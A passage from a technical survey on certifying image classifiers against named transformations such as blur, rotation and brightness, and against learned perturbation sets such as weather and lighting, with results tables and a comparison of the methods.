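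*TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) extended the approach to more distortions. Some distortions combine exactly. For example, two Gaussian blurs equal one blur whose squared radius is the sum of their squared radii. For rotation and scaling, Li and colleagues sample many settings across the allowed range, prove that the classifier tolerates small pixel changes around each sampled image, and bound how much the image can change between samples. The table compares their certified accuracy with an ordinary network's accuracy under actual attacks. Where two limits appear, the second is for ImageNet.

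| Change | CIFAR-10, ordinary, attacked | CIFAR-10, certified | ImageNet, ordinary, attacked | ImageNet, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur, squared radius up to 16 or 36 | 3.4% | 63.6% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Shift, up to 20 or 100 pixels | 4.2% | 80.8% | 46.2% | 50.0% |
| Brightness, ±40% | 42.6% | 87.0% | 18.4% | 70.0% |
| Brightness and contrast, ±40% each | 9.6% | 82.4% | 0.0% | 61.4% |
| Rotation, ±30° | 21.4% | 63.6% | 37.0% | 30.4% |
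| Scaling, ±30% | 51.2% | 58.8% | 49.8% | 26.4% |

These changes are very large in Wasserstein distance. Shifting a bright object on a black background by 20 pixels gives a distance of 20, which is about 90,000 times Levine and Feizi's median radius on CIFAR-10.

Naming a distortion also means fixing its exact formula. The brightness and contrast changes turn a pixel value x into (1 + c)x + b without cutting off values above white, so they don't describe an overexposed photograph. The shifts fill the gap at the edge with a mirror image, but a real camera would capture new scenery there. In some tests, Li and colleagues allow small deviations from the formula by adding an ℓ2 perturbation of up to 0.05. On CIFAR-10, that is less than the typical error of about 0.06 from rounding pixel values to whole brightness steps.

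Accuracy on clean images also drops. The ImageNet classifier certified for rotation gets 46% of unrotated images right, compared with 74% for the ordinary network. Because of this drop, the ordinary network, which has no guarantee, does about as well as a certified one under attacks that rotate ImageNet photographs and clearly better under attacks that rescale them.

The rotation certificates of Li and colleagues start from the original image and predict how accurate the classifier will be after rotation. A user who receives only a rotated photograph therefore cannot use them to check whether the original would have had the same label. Fischer and colleagues make this check possible by computing bounds on every original that could have produced the received image. On MNIST, with rotations of up to 10 degrees, their method certified 81% of attacked images.

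Alfarra and colleagues report much higher figures, such as 91.8% on CIFAR-10 for rotations of up to 10 degrees, but they assume a different attacker. In their proof, they add the attacker's angle to the random angle and rotate the original image once, which avoids the problem of interpolating twice. This would fit an attacker who tampers with a simulator's settings better than one who supplies a rotated photograph. They make the same assumption in their certificates for displacement fields.

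Later methods cover more transformations and take less computing time. *GSmooth* (2022) is designed for complex transformations that don't combine into a single one. *General Lipschitz* (2023) reports the best certificates up to then for most of the transformations it tests, including combinations of contrast changes and shifts. Accuracy has changed less for simpler transformations. For brightness changes of ±40% on ImageNet, the methods compared in *General Lipschitz* all have certified accuracies between 67% and 69%, close to the 70% of Li and colleagues. Their computing times differ far more, from 170 to 1,675 seconds for combined contrast and brightness changes.

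### Learning the set from examples

Nobody has a short formula for snow, frost or evening light. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, proposed learning such changes from examples, a year after they helped introduce the Wasserstein threat model. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect pairs of images in which one is a distorted version of the other.
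2. Train one network, the encoder, to summarise the distortion in each pair as a list of numbers z. Train another, the decoder g, to rebuild the distorted image from z and the original.
3. During training, penalise summaries that stray far from what a third network predicts from the original alone. This keeps the summaries of ordinary distortions close together.
4. Centre and scale z using that prediction, and define the allowed set as S(x) = {g(z, x) : ‖z‖₂ ≤ ε}. Choose ε large enough to include every summary from a separate set of pairs.

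The allowed set is now an ordinary ℓ2 ball in the space of summaries instead of pixels. Standard adversarial training and randomized smoothing work there with almost no changes. Wong and Kolter prove that when a model of this kind is well trained, its allowed set includes a close approximation of each real distortion. The set may also include images that don't resemble any real distortion, which they accept because they consider a set that is too large safer than one that is too small.

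They first tried the method on 12 common corruptions of CIFAR-10 at the highest severity, covering blur, weather and digital effects such as JPEG compression. They kept three other corruptions (Gaussian blur, spatter and a change in colour saturation) out of training. The last two columns give accuracy when an attacker searches the learned set. A radius of 3.9 includes half of the real corrupted images, and 10.2 includes three quarters.

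| Training | Clean | 12 corruptions | 3 unseen corruptions | Attack, ε = 3.9 | Attack, ε = 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 67.0% | 68.1% | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| ℓ2 adversarial | 90.8% | 74.4% | 82.8% | 48.1% | 20.6% |
| On the corrupted images | 90.6% | 87.7% | 85.0% | 37.2% | 17.8% |
| On random samples from the learned set | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.6% | 63.3% | 43.4% |
| Adversarial, in the learned set | 94.6% | 90.3% | 89.9% | 66.1% | 55.6% |

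Adversarial training in the learned set beat direct training on the corrupted images by 3 to 5 points on ordinary tests, and by much more under attack. Wong and Kolter compare 66% with 17.8%, but the 17.8% is for a larger radius. At the same radius as the 66%, direct training scored 37.2%. Training on random samples from the learned set did just as well on ordinary corrupted images, so the adversarial search helped only against an attacker.

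The 66% also mostly reflects milder effects such as defocus blur and JPEG compression, because the attacker's radius was 3.9 and even a radius of 5 leaves out fog, frost and snow. Certified accuracy was lower, at 39.4% for the best smoothed classifier at a radius of 3.9, and none of the classifiers certified any images at 10.2.

Those certificates concern images that the decoder can produce, not real photographs. The average squared error between a real corrupted image and its closest match in the set is about 0.005. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this corresponds to about 18 brightness steps per pixel, more than twice the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8. The smoothing procedure also generates its random variants from the uncorrupted image, which a deployed classifier would not have.

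In a second experiment, Wong and Kolter learned a set of realistic lighting changes from photographs of about a thousand scenes, each taken under 25 lighting conditions. The task was to label the material at each pixel, such as fabric or plastic, so the results are not directly comparable with image classification. Against the worst lighting in the full learned set, training directly on all the lighting conditions gave 27.1% accuracy and adversarial training gave 35.4%. Under ordinary lighting changes, direct training did better, with 45.2% accuracy compared with 41.7% for adversarial training. Some attacks from the full set cast dark shadows that hid the objects, so some of the remaining errors may come from images too dark to label.

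Matched pairs are hard to collect for weather because they require photographs of the same street with and without snow. Model-based robust training avoids the need for pairs by learning to translate between two separate collections, such as clear and snowy scenes, then training the classifier on the translated images. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, develops this approach and tests whether a model of variation learned on one dataset can be reused on another. The tests include CURE-TSR, the traffic-sign collection that Martínez-Martínez and colleagues used in 2026 for their learned model of snow and rain. Robey's thesis also works towards proofs for learned changes, with experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

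### Choosing between them

The options differ most in how much someone has to know beforehand.

| Allowed set | Covers | Best guarantee so far | Main cost | What someone must foresee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger Wasserstein ball | Any movement of mass within the radius | Tiny radii | Training breaks down as the radius grows | Nothing specific |
| Smooth displacements | Small shifts and warps, but no lighting changes | Full proof up to half a pixel | Up to 20 minutes per image for a larger network | That pixels will move smoothly |
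| Unbalanced transport | Movement, dimming and haze, but also drawing and erasing | None | Unknown | The relative price of light and movement |
| Named transformations | The listed changes, at large sizes | Statistical proof, including on ImageNet | Minutes per image, and lower clean accuracy | The exact formula and its range |
| Learned set | Whatever the examples show, including weather | Statistical proof for generated images only | Paired images, and about two days of training for CIFAR-10 | Examples of the distortion |

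For a fixed camera where the main concerns are rotation and brightness, named transformations are the best choice. Learned sets suit weather and lighting, though their certificates are not guarantees about real photographs. Neither is designed for unexpected distortions, although some of the benefit carries over to them. Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on blur, brightness, contrast and shifts, then tested it on a benchmark of about 20 corruptions at the highest severity. It scored 67.4%, compared with 53.9% for an ordinary network, but the benchmark includes blur, brightness and contrast, which the classifier had already seen in training.

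Wong and Kolter's results on three unseen corruptions give a rough idea of how much it helps to anticipate the distortions. Accuracy was 68.1% with ordinary training, 82.8% with ℓ2 adversarial training, and 89.9% with adversarial training in the learned set. The ℓ2 threat model is broad and uses no information about blur or spatter, yet training against it achieved about two thirds of the improvement. That share might be higher for a truly unfamiliar distortion, because Gaussian blur, one of the three, closely resembles the defocus blur in the learned set's training examples.
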